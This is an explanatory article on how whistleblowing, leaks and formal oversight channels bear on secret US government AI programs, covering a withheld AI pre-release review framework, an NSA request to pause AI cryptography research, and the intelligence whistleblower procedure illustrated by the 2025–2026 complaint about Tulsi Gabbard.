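# Whistleblowing and leaks as a check on secret AI programs

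## Secret AI programs and who can see inside them

Whistleblowing and leaks are two ways the public learns what a government or company has kept secret. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing, through a lawful channel or outside it. A leak is an unauthorized disclosure of secret information to the press or public, whatever the motive. Both have long histories in intelligence and military affairs, and both now bear on artificial intelligence because governments run or oversee some AI work in secret. A secret AI program is AI development, surveillance, targeting or sabotage whose existence, methods or rules a government, or a company working with one, withholds from the public.

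The secrecy is rarely total. Often people know that a program exists but cannot find out what its rules are or who applies them. Two American cases from the second half of 2026 show how much outsiders can learn about such programs, and from whom.

### The unpublished testing framework

In June 2026 President Donald Trump issued an executive order asking AI companies to show powerful new models to the government before releasing them. Officials finished the framework for those reviews by their August 1 deadline. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

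A few details of the White House's AI framework became public despite the secrecy. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government gets a 30-day preview of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Officials have classified the benchmarks (the tests that score a model's abilities) and their thresholds. Constantin described the framework document as unclassified but unpublished.

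The people who have read the White House's secret AI review framework work mostly for the government or for large companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. In August the White House previewed the framework with selected technology firms and largely left out smaller developers and those who publish their models for anyone to run, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organizations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework, partly because, they argued, secret rules favor the companies that have seen them. Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers on October 6, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). A week later, it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether a company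 under review may share its model with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. On September 1 it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the administration had not disclosed the arrangement's contents, participating companies or legal basis. In the suit, filed in federal court in Washington, the group called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

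The government answered quickly, with 132 pages. Marcus (2026) showed the first batch on September 15 in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, and it was almost entirely grayed out. The legible parts established little more than that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were party to the correspondence.

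Later releases disclosed even less. The two sides agreed in September on producing documents, but the administration then declined to hand over the important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the October 30 refusal letter. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives its legal reason. The index showed that the framework is a seven-page document dated July 31, 2026, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 records were mostly emails telling AI labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The only record the government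 cited on its legal authority was a draft executive order from May.

Two months of litigation revealed only the framework's title, date and page count. The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which applies only to properly classified information, but in August Constantin had called the document unclassified. Either someone classified it afterward or the early account was wrong about its status. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of November 6.

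The review may also be less voluntary than officials suggest. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for eavesdropping and code-breaking, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei could not say why officials keep this quiet. The civilian side of the review is also hard to see into. Officials at the Commerce Department's nominally independent center for AI standards had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press sources in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

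### The NSA's request on cryptography research

The other case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice of its own that day, the NSA referred to "a significant threat", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, as The Rupture Brief recounted in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

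The next day The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The government had not mentioned such a request. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, noted that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report.

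On December 5 the two companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected and the public faced no immediate threat. They did not mention the NSA's request or any pause. They did cite, in what reads like a polite objection, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

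Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, added Google to the companies that had paused, and dated Anthropic's halt to October and Google's to November. According to the same sources, the NSA was considering rules that would require AI company staff to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei's account differs a little, tracing the private talks back to the summer and leaving it unclear whether every company complied.

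The reason for the secrecy, VandeHei wrote, was that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it against encryption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the government was right to decide who sees such research and when. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Outsiders have little basis for judging the dispute, since the findings remain secret and no official has published the terms of the request.

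In these two cases, the public learned from official releases that the framework exists, that companies had found weaknesses, and that everyone should move to newer encryption. The lawsuit added the names of two officials and the catalog details of the October index. Nearly everything about how the government was using its power came from unnamed sources: the request to pause, the companies that complied, the proposed clearances, and the models turned back. Some of those sources may not have been leakers, since a White House or an agency sometimes authorizes someone to speak anonymously. Readers of the Times and Reuters stories cannot tell whether the sources were authorized.

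### Development, surveillance and targeting, sabotage

The chance that an insider speaks depends first on who the insiders are, and that varies with what the program does.

Development means building and testing AI systems. The people who know about it are mainly company researchers, engineers and executives, plus a few officials. Most hold no security clearance and stay quiet because of a contract with their employer. The cryptography work fits this description for now. If the NSA's proposed rules took effect, fewer people would know about the work, and criminal secrecy law would bind those who did. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work because the government might classify it.

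Surveillance and targeting programs use AI to search communications, images or records and pick out people for officials to watch, detain or attack. Such a system is useful only if many people use it, so those who know about it include analysts, operators and their commanders, as well as the contractors who wrote the software and the lawyers who approved it. Most see only their own part of the work and little of the overall policy. The people under surveillance normally know nothing about it. Even routine military uses of AI can be hard to learn about. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) describes a suit on behalf of The War Horse, a news organization that wanted to know how senior military officials use generative AI tools.

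Sabotage means secretly damaging a rival's equipment, software or research, and it is the type of program that the fewest people know about. When a US intelligence agency does it as covert action, the president must approve it in a written document called a finding. Planners, a few technical specialists and senior officials know, and the president may limit notice in Congress to the Gang of Eight, who are the party leaders of both houses and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. The military follows different legal rules for its secret cyber operations and reports them to the armed services committees. The target may see machines fail without learning that anyone caused it.

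A program can fall into more than one of these categories. A model that finds flaws in encryption is a product of development, but it would be a surveillance tool if an intelligence agency used it. Access to the same discovery can shrink from several hundred uncleared colleagues to a short list of cleared ones.

### Clearances and compartments

Classified information is anything a government has formally marked as secret. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage officials expect disclosure to cause. To see classified information, a person must have a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and must sign a promise not to disclose it. They must also have a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that particular information.

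A compartment further restricts a secret to a named list of cleared people. Intelligence agencies use compartments mainly to protect sources and methods, and the military has a parallel system of special access programs. New members sign another agreement when they are "read in." A colleague with a Top Secret clearance at the next desk may not know the compartment exists. For a few of the most sensitive military programs, the secretary of defense may waive the usual written report to Congress and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee.

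Compartments in a secret AI program serve their purpose of limiting the harm that a single spy or careless employee can do, but they also make oversight harder. As more of a program is divided into compartments, fewer people can compare what its managers say with what it does. Someone who sees only one piece may not recognize a fault that would be obvious to a person who saw two.

### The ordinary checks

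Several institutions are supposed to catch wrongdoing inside secret programs without help from the press, but each relies on information that others supply.

Internal lawyers are the earliest check. Agency counsel and, for large questions, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advise on whether a program is lawful before or while it runs. They advise only when asked, and their advice is only as good as the facts that program managers give them. Compartments can nearly eliminate this check. In a joint 2009 report, the inspectors general of five agencies found that John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel with access to the warrantless surveillance program for well over a year after President George W. Bush authorized it in October 2001. Outsiders usually cannot read the lawyers' advice. The withheld draft order in the Protect Democracy case includes, by the government's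 description, a discussion of legal authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel.

An inspector general works inside a US agency, investigating it and receiving complaints. Inspectors general can demand documents and interview staff, and those in the intelligence agencies hold high security clearances. But they can audit only the programs they know about. The NSA's own inspector general gained access to the Bush surveillance program only in 2002, months after it began. The heads of some intelligence and defense agencies can also stop an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, though they must then explain their decision to Congress. When no audit is under way, oversight largely depends on whether an employee complains.

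Congress created the House and Senate intelligence committees in the 1970s, after investigations into intelligence abuses, to oversee the intelligence agencies. The agencies must by law keep them "fully and currently informed". The committees control budgets and can call witnesses, which gives them more power over the agencies than any other body outside the executive branch. But they learn of secret activities mainly from the agencies that conduct them. The CIA began using harsh interrogation methods in 2002 and first briefed the full Senate committee in September 2006, according to the committee's later study. Members who object to what they hear in a closed briefing generally cannot tell voters, or even most colleagues. The AI testing framework is a White House arrangement with private companies, so it does not clearly fall under any committee's right to regular intelligence briefings.

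To challenge a secret program in court, someone must have enough evidence to show that the government injured them, which is hard when the injury is itself secret. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the journalists, lawyers and rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Officials can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a lawsuit, which sometimes ends the case. A special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, reviews some surveillance in advance, but it usually hears only from the government and relies heavily on the government's account of how well it has followed earlier orders.

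Anyone can file an information request, but requests are the weakest of these checks on a wholly secret program because the requester must know roughly what to ask for. Protect Democracy could ask for the testing framework because officials had announced that it was finished. The agency searches its own records and describes the results itself. A judge may inspect the records privately but often relies on the agency's written explanation, especially where national security is concerned. Agencies may also refuse to confirm or deny that any records exist, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover a private company's own files. Delays weaken this check further. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025 and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to process a simple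 request.

### Whether insiders are the last channel

Some conclude from this dependence that when the managers of a secret program tell nobody about it, or tell overseers something false, only an insider can correct the record. Lawyers rule on the facts in the memo they receive, and committees rely on the briefings they get. Judges and people who request records get involved later, if at all. On this view, an AI program that breaks the law inside a tight compartment will keep doing so until someone with access objects.

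Defenders of the ordinary checks reply that the public sees a biased sample. People hear about the failures, but when a lawyer blocks an unlawful plan or a committee cuts its budget, the episode stays classified. Some successes have surfaced years later. In March 2004, senior Justice Department officials concluded that part of the Bush surveillance program lacked legal support, and James Comey, then acting attorney general, refused to approve its renewal. After several officials prepared to resign, Bush changed the program, which the public did not yet know existed. In May 2004, the CIA's inspector general completed a critical review of the agency's interrogation program. A substantial part of it became public only in 2009.

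The reply is right about the sample, and it defeats the claim that only public disclosure ever works. But it doesn't show how often the checks succeed, because nobody outside can count the successes. The 2004 episode is also mixed evidence. The lawyers acted only after someone had let them into the compartment, more than two years after the program started. The wider public learned of the program in December 2005 because The New York Times published what unnamed officials had told it. On this evidence, it is hard to deny the narrower claim that a secret program can be checked only if someone inside is willing to tell the truth to whoever does the checking, whether or not that is a newspaper.

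A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing, while a leaker discloses information without permission. An engineer who takes evidence of an illegal surveillance tool to an inspector general is a whistleblower but not a leaker. An engineer who gives the same evidence to a reporter is both, and an official who passes along a secret to win a policy argument is only a leaker. Reuters' sources on the NSA request described frustration among researchers and nearly two months of lost work at Anthropic. Those are complaints about a policy, and the published account does not allege that anyone broke the law. If the sources lacked permission to speak, they are better described as leakers than as whistleblowers.

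US law treats whistleblowers and leakers very differently. An intelligence employee who follows the prescribed complaint procedure can lawfully take classified evidence of serious wrongdoing as far as Congress. One who takes it to the press risks prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, which prosecutors use against most people who leak national defense secrets and which does not accept good motives as a defense.

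## The legal route for a US intelligence whistleblower

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which protects most federal employees who report wrongdoing, excludes the intelligence agencies, so their employees have a separate system for reporting lawfully to Congress. The act can protect an employee of an ordinary department who gives a reporter unclassified evidence of wrongdoing, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group. It would not protect a CIA analyst who did the same. Congress and President Barack Obama have built the separate system piece by piece since 1998, sometimes after a case exposed a gap.

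### How the law developed

DeVine (2024), in the Congressional Research Service report *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, traces this history from the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. Congress had concluded that its intelligence committees might be missing information because employees had no established way to report it and feared punishment if they tried. The act created a procedure for taking an "urgent concern", the legal category for serious intelligence wrongdoing, to an inspector general and then to the committees. Despite its name, the act did not protect employees from retaliation, so someone fired for following the procedure had no remedy under it.

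In 2010 Congress created the inspector general of the intelligence community, whose work spans all the US intelligence agencies and offices (now 18). It also banned reprisals for complaints to the new office but set no standards for enforcing the ban. President Obama set some in October 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19. The directive forbade agencies to punish an employee for a protected disclosure through a personnel decision or the loss of a security clearance. It required agencies to review claims of reprisal and allowed an appeal to a panel of inspectors general. A disclosure was protected only if it stayed inside the executive branch and went to a supervisor, an agency head, an inspector general or someone they had designated.

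A later president could have withdrawn the directive, but in 2014 Congress wrote its protections into a statute, which also added the intelligence committees and their members to the list of permitted recipients. Neither the directive nor the statute protected the jobs of contractors' employees. Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor, gave this lack of protection as a reason for not using official channels. Congress extended protection to contractors' employees in January 2018.

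The next gap appeared in August 2019, when an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, then the inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent. Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, was supposed to send it to Congress within seven days but instead consulted White House lawyers and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Justice Department lawyers advised that the president was not a member of the intelligence community and that his phone call was not an intelligence activity, and concluded that Maguire had no duty to forward the complaint. Congress received it on September 25, after the White House had released its record of the call.

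Congress responded in 2022 by giving inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what is an urgent concern. The Justice Department can no longer overrule them as it overruled Atkinson. But the decision now rests with one official, who works under the general supervision of the director of national intelligence. The president can remove that official on 30 days' notice to Congress, and Trump removed Atkinson in April 2020. The rule is therefore a strong protection only when the inspector general is independent.

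### One complaint, step by step

Suppose an NSA analyst believes the agency is using an AI tool to search Americans' messages without legal authority. The statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§416 Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community* lets the analyst report this to the Defense Department's inspector general or the inspector general of the intelligence community. FBI employees may go to the Justice Department's inspector general, and the CIA has its own inspector general.

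The complaint should be in writing, though the office must write it down for anyone who cannot. The analyst may lawfully give classified evidence to an inspector general if they follow the security rules for doing so. A 2024 amendment extended this to people who had no clearance for what they disclose, which matters for most AI company staff. The amendment does not excuse anyone who takes classified papers home.

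The analyst must also intend to report to Congress. Otherwise the complaint is an ordinary one, which an inspector general may investigate but does not have to pass on.

The inspector general then decides whether the matter is an urgent concern. Under the main statute, which PolicyRisk's *§3033 Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* reproduces as of April 2026, the term covers a "serious or flagrant" problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. The problem must be a matter of national security, not a difference of opinion about policy. A false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity also qualifies, as does willfully withholding a material fact from Congress or punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern.

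Unlawful searches of Americans' messages would easily fit this definition, but other worries about AI would be harder to classify. For example, an analyst might think that a targeting model makes too many mistakes, or that officials approved it after too little testing. The analyst could call this a serious deficiency, and a manager could answer that how much error to accept is a policy question. Unless the program broke a written rule, the inspector general would have to choose between the two descriptions.

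The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, starting from the day the employee confirms that they intend to go to Congress. Until 2024, the period started when the complaint arrived. If the complaint appears credible, the inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The director may add comments but has no power under the procedure to withhold the complaint. The inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days.

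The official who has to forward a complaint may be the person it accuses. If a complaint passes through an individual agency and the agency's head has a conflict of interest, the head returns it to the inspector general, who sends it to the director of national intelligence and, for Pentagon agencies, also to the secretary of defense. The section of the law on the intelligence community's own inspector general has no such provision for complaints about the director. The nearest substitute is that inspector general's separate duty to report to the committees when an investigation focuses on a senior intelligence official.

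If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the analyst may go to the committees directly. First they must give the director, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice that they intend to contact Congress. They must then obtain and follow the director's instructions for doing so securely. The statute sets no deadline for those instructions. The Freedom of the Press Foundation objects that the system depends on the director's good faith, and cites a 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, that took months to reach Congress. While waiting, the analyst may tell a committee member or staffer only that a complaint exists and when they filed it. Courts cannot review the actions of the director or the inspector general.

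It is less clear what happens to a complaint that falls outside the definition of an urgent concern. In the flowchart that the inspector general's office publishes, the procedure ends there. The chart offers the direct route to Congress only to people whose complaints were urgent but not credible, so under this reading a finding that a complaint is not urgent is a greater obstacle than a finding that it is not credible. DeVine reads the 1998 act more broadly, as a way to inform the committees whether or not anyone judges the matter urgent. Past practice matched that reading. Atkinson told Congress in 2019 that earlier directors had given instructions for passing on even complaints that did not meet the definition.

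A bill in Congress would fix one of these problems. Under section 306 of the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, in the text published by the U.S. Congress, an employee could contact the committees without the director's instructions if the director sent none within seven calendar days. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden welcomed the provision but pointed out that it does not help whistleblowers who fear retaliation if the director sees the details of their complaint. The committee voted 9 to 8, along party lines, against Wyden's amendment to restore wider protections that its earlier bills had included. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version of the annual bill on July 20.

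### Protection from reprisal

The ban on reprisals covers most of the ways an agency can punish a whistleblower, including dismissal, demotion, transfer, a poor performance review, an order to undergo psychiatric testing, and the loss of a clearance. It does not protect people who go to the press or who are pursuing a personal grievance or a disagreement with management. An agency can also defend a clearance decision by showing that it would probably have done the same without the disclosure. Agencies can often argue this, since few employees have a spotless record.

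An employee who suffers reprisal complains first to the inspector general of their own agency. After a final decision there, they have 60 days to request an external review panel, according to *What Are My IC Protections?*, a guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The inspector general of the intelligence community decides whether to convene one. If a panel is convened, staff from three uninvolved inspector general offices have 270 days to reach a decision. The panel can recommend a remedy, such as giving the employee their job back. The agency must consider the recommendation but may reject it.

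Most federal employees can appeal to a court after procedures like these, but intelligence employees have much less recourse. The 2014 provisions on clearances allow neither judicial review nor private lawsuits to enforce them. The Supreme Court had already made such suits hard to win in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy had denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, partly because of his criminal record, and then dismissed him because his job required one. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. The Court held, 5 to 3, that the board could review whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the denial was justified. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting who might betray a secret is a judgment for the executive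 branch. Lower courts have since used *Egan* to dismiss many suits alleging that a clearance decision was discriminatory or retaliatory.

An agency can stop a whistleblower from doing their job without firing them, by suspending their security clearance. A judge will rarely examine the reasons for the suspension. Under the 2014 statute, agencies must, where practicable, let government employees stay employed during an appeal, but a person without access to classified information may have little to do in the meantime.

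The main argument for this deference is that mistakenly granting a clearance can do far more harm than mistakenly denying one, and that officials might have to reveal secrets in court to defend their judgment. This is a good reason to keep classified evidence out of open court, but not to let an agency disregard a panel of inspectors general's staff, who have clearances and can examine the evidence in private. *Egan* does not rule out a binding panel, because the majority left room for Congress to provide otherwise.

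### Half a year of complaints

The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community opened 318 complaints between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 247 in the previous six months, according to its *Semiannual Report* (2026). Seven people filed urgent concerns, none of which the office sent to Congress.

It ruled that three of the seven did not meet the definition. Two more came from people who were not legally entitled to use the procedure. One complainant withdrew their intent to report to Congress, and one case was still open.

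The complaints may have been weak. One of the three that did not meet the definition concerned the handling of an employment discrimination case, which is far from an intelligence abuse. Another alleged that an employee had told a subordinate to collect information on Americans, but the complainant testified that no collection took place, and other witnesses disputed the complainant's account of the conversation. Judging by these summaries, an honest inspector general could have made the same decisions. But the summaries come from the office that made the decisions, and the public cannot read the complaints.

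The other complaint that did not meet the definition is harder to dismiss. It accused intelligence employees of abusing their authority in violation of Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities. The office faulted the complainant for lacking firsthand knowledge of the officials' intent and for producing no documents or witnesses. It received further evidence after the 14 days had run out and said it might investigate under its general powers. That standard of proof is demanding for a complaint that only has to *appear* credible. It would be especially hard to meet inside a compartment, where an employee may have no access to the memos that would prove the charge.

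A larger problem with the figures is that they cover only the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. The NSA, the CIA and other agencies have their own inspectors general, and employees may prefer to complain to them. In 2019 Congress required a system to notify the central office of such complaints. The office acknowledges that it still compiles reports by hand from "the few participating" offices and that they arrive too late to be of much use. Of the 318 complaints, 111 came from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 101 from the general public, and only 17 from the NSA and 14 from the CIA. These numbers are a poor measure of how much wrongdoing NSA employees have seen or reported.

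These counts also don't measure how many people stayed silent. Seven urgent concerns in six months is very few for an office that oversees programs employing about 120,000 people, but the number could be low because employees are content or because they are afraid to report. The rise in total complaints could likewise reflect more misconduct, more publicity or more trust in the hotline.

The figures on reprisals have the same weakness, but they show how long cases take. The office completed six reprisal investigations and partly substantiated one, in which an employee claimed to have gone unpaid for some work and lost two promotions after making a protected disclosure. Four of the six have case numbers beginning with 23, which suggests they opened in 2023. The office also received five new requests for external panels, closed three, and had 28 under evaluation. At three closures every six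 months, it would take more than four years to clear those 28, even if no new ones arrived.

The inspector general, Christopher Fox, also reported "substantive delays" in getting information from the agencies. The law gives his office direct access to their records, whatever the classification or compartment, but the office has no technical access to most records held outside the director's own office and often has to request them. The people who answer a request may be under investigation themselves or close to someone who is, which Fox said created opportunities to conceal or obstruct. The office has 14 days to assess an urgent concern, so a short delay in getting records could decide the outcome.

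### An engineer at a Pentagon contractor

Companies do much of the government's AI work, so people who have never worked for an intelligence agency also need to be able to use the route. For example, an engineer at an AI company with a Pentagon contract might be maintaining a system that sorts intercepted communications and notice that operators are using it to track Americans whom no court order seems to cover.

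Whether the engineer can file an urgent concern depends on the company's customer. Several parts of the Pentagon are legally part of the intelligence community, including the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the armed services. If the company works for one of these, the engineer can file as the NSA analyst did. If its only customer is a combat command or a Pentagon technology office, the company may not count as an intelligence contractor, even if the software and the violation are the same.

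One of the seven complaints failed in this way. Someone alleged that a defense contractor had used Top Secret information to produce reports and sold them to foreign militaries as "open-source intelligence." The complainant's employer was not part of the intelligence community or one of its contractors, so the complainant lacked standing, and the office never ruled on whether the matter was urgent. It referred the allegation to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. They may have investigated it thoroughly, but the referral did not set a 14-day deadline or require anyone to tell the intelligence committees.

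An engineer might not know whether they work for an intelligence contractor. A subcontractor's staff may know only the name of the company above them, and a compartment can conceal who is using the product. Some secret arrangements involve no contract. If an AI company restricts its research because the NSA asked it to, as companies reportedly did with cryptography in 2026, its researchers would qualify as employees of an intelligence contractor only if the company also held an intelligence contract.

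If the engineer does have standing, the next difficulty is evidence. The engineer can describe what the system did, when and at whose request, but has probably never seen the legal authority for the surveillance and cannot rule out a secret court order. Judging by the complaint that the office rejected for speculating about motives, the engineer would do better to report only the searches and let the inspector general find out whether anyone had authorized them.

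Retaliation against a contractor's employee can also be indirect. In one of the six reprisal cases, a contractor working for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence alleged that two government employees had revoked the contractor's computer access, blocked a necessary polygraph test and urged the contracting company to drop the contractor. The office did not substantiate the claim. The 2018 law would forbid such acts against the engineer, but the engineer would still have to seek a remedy through inspectors general rather than a court.

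Without standing, the engineer can still use several other channels. The inspector general of the intelligence community may accept a complaint about intelligence programs from "any person," but the complaint would not have the guaranteed path to Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general runs a hotline and can investigate military programs that are not formally part of intelligence. The FBI can investigate crimes. The engineer could also complain inside the company, and new laws written for AI company staff may apply.

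The engineer might have better protection against reprisal than an intelligence employee. A separate statute forbids defense contractors to punish workers for telling an inspector general, a member of Congress, a contracting official or a responsible manager about violations of law connected with a Pentagon contract. A worker who complains to the Pentagon's inspector general and gets no relief can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. But the statute largely excludes disclosures about work for intelligence agencies, so the same contract that would qualify the engineer to file an urgent concern could also deny them the right to sue. The statute also does not allow any more people to receive classified evidence lawfully.

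## The complaint about Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 an intelligence employee who remains anonymous reported an urgent concern about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. The case is a rare public test of the lawful route for reporting information that almost nobody is allowed to see. The employee followed the procedure, but congressional leaders first read a redacted copy of the complaint more than nine months later. For most of that time the employee was waiting for Gabbard's instructions on how to contact Congress securely.

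### What the employee alleged

Christopher Fox, the inspector general of the intelligence community, summarized two allegations in a letter to the intelligence committees dated February 2, 2026. The first was that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes. The second was that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, also for political purposes. Fox did not describe the report or the potential crime, according to Bertrand in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*.

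CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals* reports that a senior intelligence official and the employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, confirmed that the complaint included details of an NSA intercept. In the intercepted call, two foreign nationals discussed a person close to President Trump. Bakaj said his client accused Gabbard of taking a paper copy to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and of telling the NSA to send the details only to Gabbard instead of distributing a report in the normal way. Analysts could not tell whether the two foreigners were gossiping or deliberately spreading false information.

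That uncertainty could have been an innocent reason to hold the report back. In the Washington Examiner's *Did Tulsi Gabbard cover up a whistleblower complaint?* (2026), former NSA analyst John Schindler said he and a supervisor once suppressed a report on an intercepted conversation because they could not corroborate it, and he still thinks they were right. But he also found it very unusual for a director to intervene personally. Gabbard's office said that everything she did was within her legal authority, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard's office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint*.

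### From the first filing to Congress

The first filing, in mid-April 2025, was one page long. The employee left out compartmented information because they did not know who in the inspector general's office would read it, according to a letter that Bakaj and his co-counsel Mark Zaid wrote for Whistleblower Aid (2026), a nonprofit legal group. Investigators then asked for the evidence, and the employee completed the submission on May 21.

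In between, on May 9, Gabbard had placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office, where he still reported to her. The lawyers included this in their chronology but did not allege that Kirk handled the complaint.

Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, finished her review on June 4, 14 days after the employee completed the submission. She found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not determine whether they appeared credible. The employee could therefore go directly to the intelligence committees after getting security instructions from the director. The employee asked for the instructions on June 6, and Johnson's acting counsel passed the request to Gabbard's acting general counsel the same day.

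On June 9 Johnson received new evidence and issued a supplement. She now found that the first allegation did not appear credible and still could not assess the second. Fox later wrote that the supplement had no legal effect on the employee's right to go to Congress. The employee's lawyers say nobody told their client about the supplement until Fox's letter came out eight months later, despite the statute's three-day limit for such notices. Johnson's office closed the file in June and took no further investigative steps.

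The office kept asking for the instructions at least once a month. Fox took over in October. He had been a senior adviser to Gabbard, according to his biography from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). His staff briefed him on the complaint the day after he was sworn in, and he made it a priority. The employee's lawyers wrote to Gabbard on November 21 but got no instructions. Fox raised the matter with her on December 4, and on January 30 she gave final approval to send the complaint to Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*.

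Fox's office hand-delivered copies to the Gang of Eight, who had to return them after reading and could not take notes. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, say the delivery was on February 2. Bertrand and Nextgov/FCW say the lawmakers got access on February 3.

### Two explanations for eight months

Fox attributed the delay to the complaint's complex classification, a 43-day government shutdown that began in October, and staff turnover. He called the underlying intelligence report the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent concern. The agency that produced it would normally have described it only in oral briefings to the Gang of Eight. The Independent reported that the White House also reviewed the complaint for executive privilege, the president's power to keep some internal communications confidential.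 Gabbard told Fox in December that her former acting general counsel had never mentioned the request for instructions. Her new general counsel, Jack Dever, blamed the employee for putting highly classified intelligence into the intake form.

Bakaj and Zaid denied that the form contained any compartmented information. They wrote that after eight months it was hard to conclude anything except that Gabbard was "deliberately obstructing" their client. Klepper (2026) reported in *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* that Warner called the delay an attempt to bury the complaint.

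The shutdown explains very little of the delay, since it began almost four months after the employee asked for instructions and lasted about six weeks. Classification is a better reason, because a careless transfer could have exposed how the NSA collected the call. But the inspector general's office had hand-delivered another highly sensitive complaint to Congress in 2020, so it already had a way to deliver this one.

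Gabbard's statement that she did not know about the request is difficult to check. If true, it explains the delay up to December 4, though the failure would still have been in her own office. It does not explain why she took another 57 days to approve the delivery. But the dates don't prove that she meant to obstruct anyone, since similar delays could have occurred if her office mislaid the request during a change of staff and then handled a dangerous document too cautiously.

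### The missing deadline

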